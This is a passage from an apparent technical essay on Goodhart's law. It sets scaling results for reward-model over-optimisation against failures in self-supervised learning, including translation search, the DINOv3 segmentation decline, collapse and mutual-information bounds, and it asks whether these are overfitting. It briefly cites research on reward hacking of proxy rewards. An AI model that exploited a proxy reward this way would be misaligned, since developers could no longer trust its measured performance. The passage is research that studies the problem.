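
They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the best gold score each could reach. The square root of $\ln C$, where $C$ is the number of comparisons, explained 97–99% of the variation in these scores when the comparisons were error-free and about 95–96% when they were noisy. Under this formula, squaring the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula also implies that developers should let the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less divergence gives up some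 of the possible gain, and allowing more risks over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model on fresh data $k$ times during optimisation should add $\beta d\ln k$ to the final gold score, so each doubling of $k$ adds the same amount. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

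### Sorting the self-supervised cases

Aouad and colleagues define over-optimisation strictly, as the regime where raising the proxy lowers the true reward. By that standard, the best-known failures of self-supervised proxies fall into three patterns.

| Case | What happens to the goal | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| More thorough search for probable translations | BLEU goes from 29.3 to 30.3, then to 2.1 | Goal falls |
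| Longer training of DINOv3 | Segmentation improves, then declines | Goal falls |
| Mutual information of invertible encoders | Accuracy varies while the information stays the same | Proxy ties |
| Feature suppression | Encoders with different features share the lowest loss | Proxy ties |
| Collapse under a bare agreement loss | Useful and constant encoders share the lowest loss | Proxy ties |
| Loose bounds on mutual information | Accuracy improves although the true information does not | Error helps |

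A useful test of whether a case fits Goodhart's law is whether optimising the same proxy less would have given a better result. Translation passes, because beam search gives better translations than complete search, which optimises the model's score fully. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because the most probable outputs are very unlike typical ones. The score's error also depends on the output, since the score favours short translations.

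DINOv3 also passes the test, because its dense features were better after 200,000 updates than after a million. It is a less clear example, though, because its training loss compares the student with a teacher that keeps changing, so a low loss doesn't mean quite the same thing late in training as it does early on. ImageNet accuracy is a fixed measure, but the team only monitored it and did not train on it. The decline was also avoidable, since Gram anchoring restored the segmentation score with almost no drop in accuracy. Reward models have no obvious counterpart to this repair, which improved performance on the goal while keeping the proxy high.

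When encoders tie on the proxy, the amount of optimisation does not determine whether the chosen one is useful. Suppose that a hundred encoders share the best possible score and ten of them are useful. Picking one by its score gives a one-in-ten chance of a useful encoder, and stricter selection does not improve those odds. Score and usefulness were never related among those hundred encoders, so optimisation did not break a relationship between them. The case arguably resembles the weak form of the law, in which the goal stops responding to the proxy, but stopping earlier would not help anyone find the ten useful encoders.

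Robinson and colleagues linked a lower loss to worse recognition of shape and texture, but they compared separate encoders rather than following one through training. Their result therefore doesn't show that feature suppression makes an encoder worse as training continues. Kakati's encoders are a better candidate for over-optimisation, because they lost something they had already learned. He suggests that feature suppression may have been the cause. If it was, then suppression can also take the form of over-optimisation.

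Collapse is the hardest case to classify. An encoder that gives 1 to every fox crop and −1 to every hare crop has a loss of zero, but so does one that gives 0 to everything. Training can reach the constant encoder by shrinking its outputs, and on that path the loss falls as the encoder becomes less useful. This matches the curve in Khalaf and colleagues' analysis that declines from the start, and the strict definition, taken literally, would include it. But "over-optimisation" implies that some smaller amount of optimisation would have been right. For bare agreement that amount is probably close to none, so it seems more natural to say that the objective was wrong from the beginning. Without its stop-gradient, SimSiam ended up less accurate than the random network from Grill and colleagues' experiment.

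A loose bound on mutual information can be useful because of its error. Let $I$ be the true mutual information between two views and $I-b$ the estimate, where $b$ is the estimator's shortfall. Tschannen and colleagues' invertible encoders all had the same $I$, so the estimate could rise only if $b$ fell, and accuracy rose along with it. The selection model treats the error as noise unrelated to the goal, but here the error was the only part of the estimate that varied with accuracy. An exact estimate would have been the same for every encoder, so maximising it would not have produced the benefit.

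In the same experiments, the most flexible critic gave the highest estimate and almost the worst encoders. This comparison does not show ordinary over-optimisation, because each critic defines a different proxy. Over-optimisation would mean that optimising a single proxy further made the encoders worse, and with the simple critic it made them better.

### Whether overfitting explains the falling goals

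Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples and the goal includes performance on new ones. By that description, the cases in which performance on the goal falls would fit the law even if, as a sceptic may say, they are just overfitting. They do resemble overfitting, since the curves look similar and stopping early helps with both.

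Ordinary overfitting is easy to recognise because the score gets worse on new samples from the same source, and more data delays or removes the problem. Reward models show a similar pattern. Training on four times as many comparisons made Gao and colleagues' proxies substantially better, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

The self-supervised cases mostly lack these signs. Kakati's encoders got worse even though every training image was new, DINO's segmentation score fell even when its training and test photographs came from the same set, and the chemical models' loss on the molecules in the later tasks kept falling. In translation, the decline involves no training, since complete search and beam search use the same finished model. More data of the same kind would not necessarily help either, since Yoshida and colleagues showed that even a perfect model's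 most probable output can be bad.

If "overfitting" covers every case in which a proxy improves while its goal gets worse, the word only names what happened and doesn't explain it. The narrower meaning is also more useful in practice. Developers catch ordinary overfitting by watching the loss on held-out data, but this would not have caught the decline in the chemical models, because their held-out loss was improving too. Detecting that decline required measuring something closer to the goal.

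### Whether anyone wanted mutual information

Another objection is that mutual information was only a means to a good representation. If so, an encoder that produces a good representation has not failed, even if its estimate of mutual information is poor.

Loose bounds on mutual information are better not called a Goodhart effect, because the law concerns a measure and a goal, and mutual information is an intermediate quantity between them. An estimate can be far from the true mutual information and still serve the goal well.

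The objection is a weaker defence of the claim that maximising mutual information explains why these methods work. People used that claim to choose objectives and to justify the search for tighter bounds, so they were treating mutual information as a guide to usefulness, whether or not they valued it for its own sake. It failed as a guide because encoders of very different quality had the same mutual information. Wanting a proxy only as a means doesn't excuse its failure either. Nobody wants probable text for its own sake, but when a search for it returns an empty translation, the reader is left without the translation they needed.
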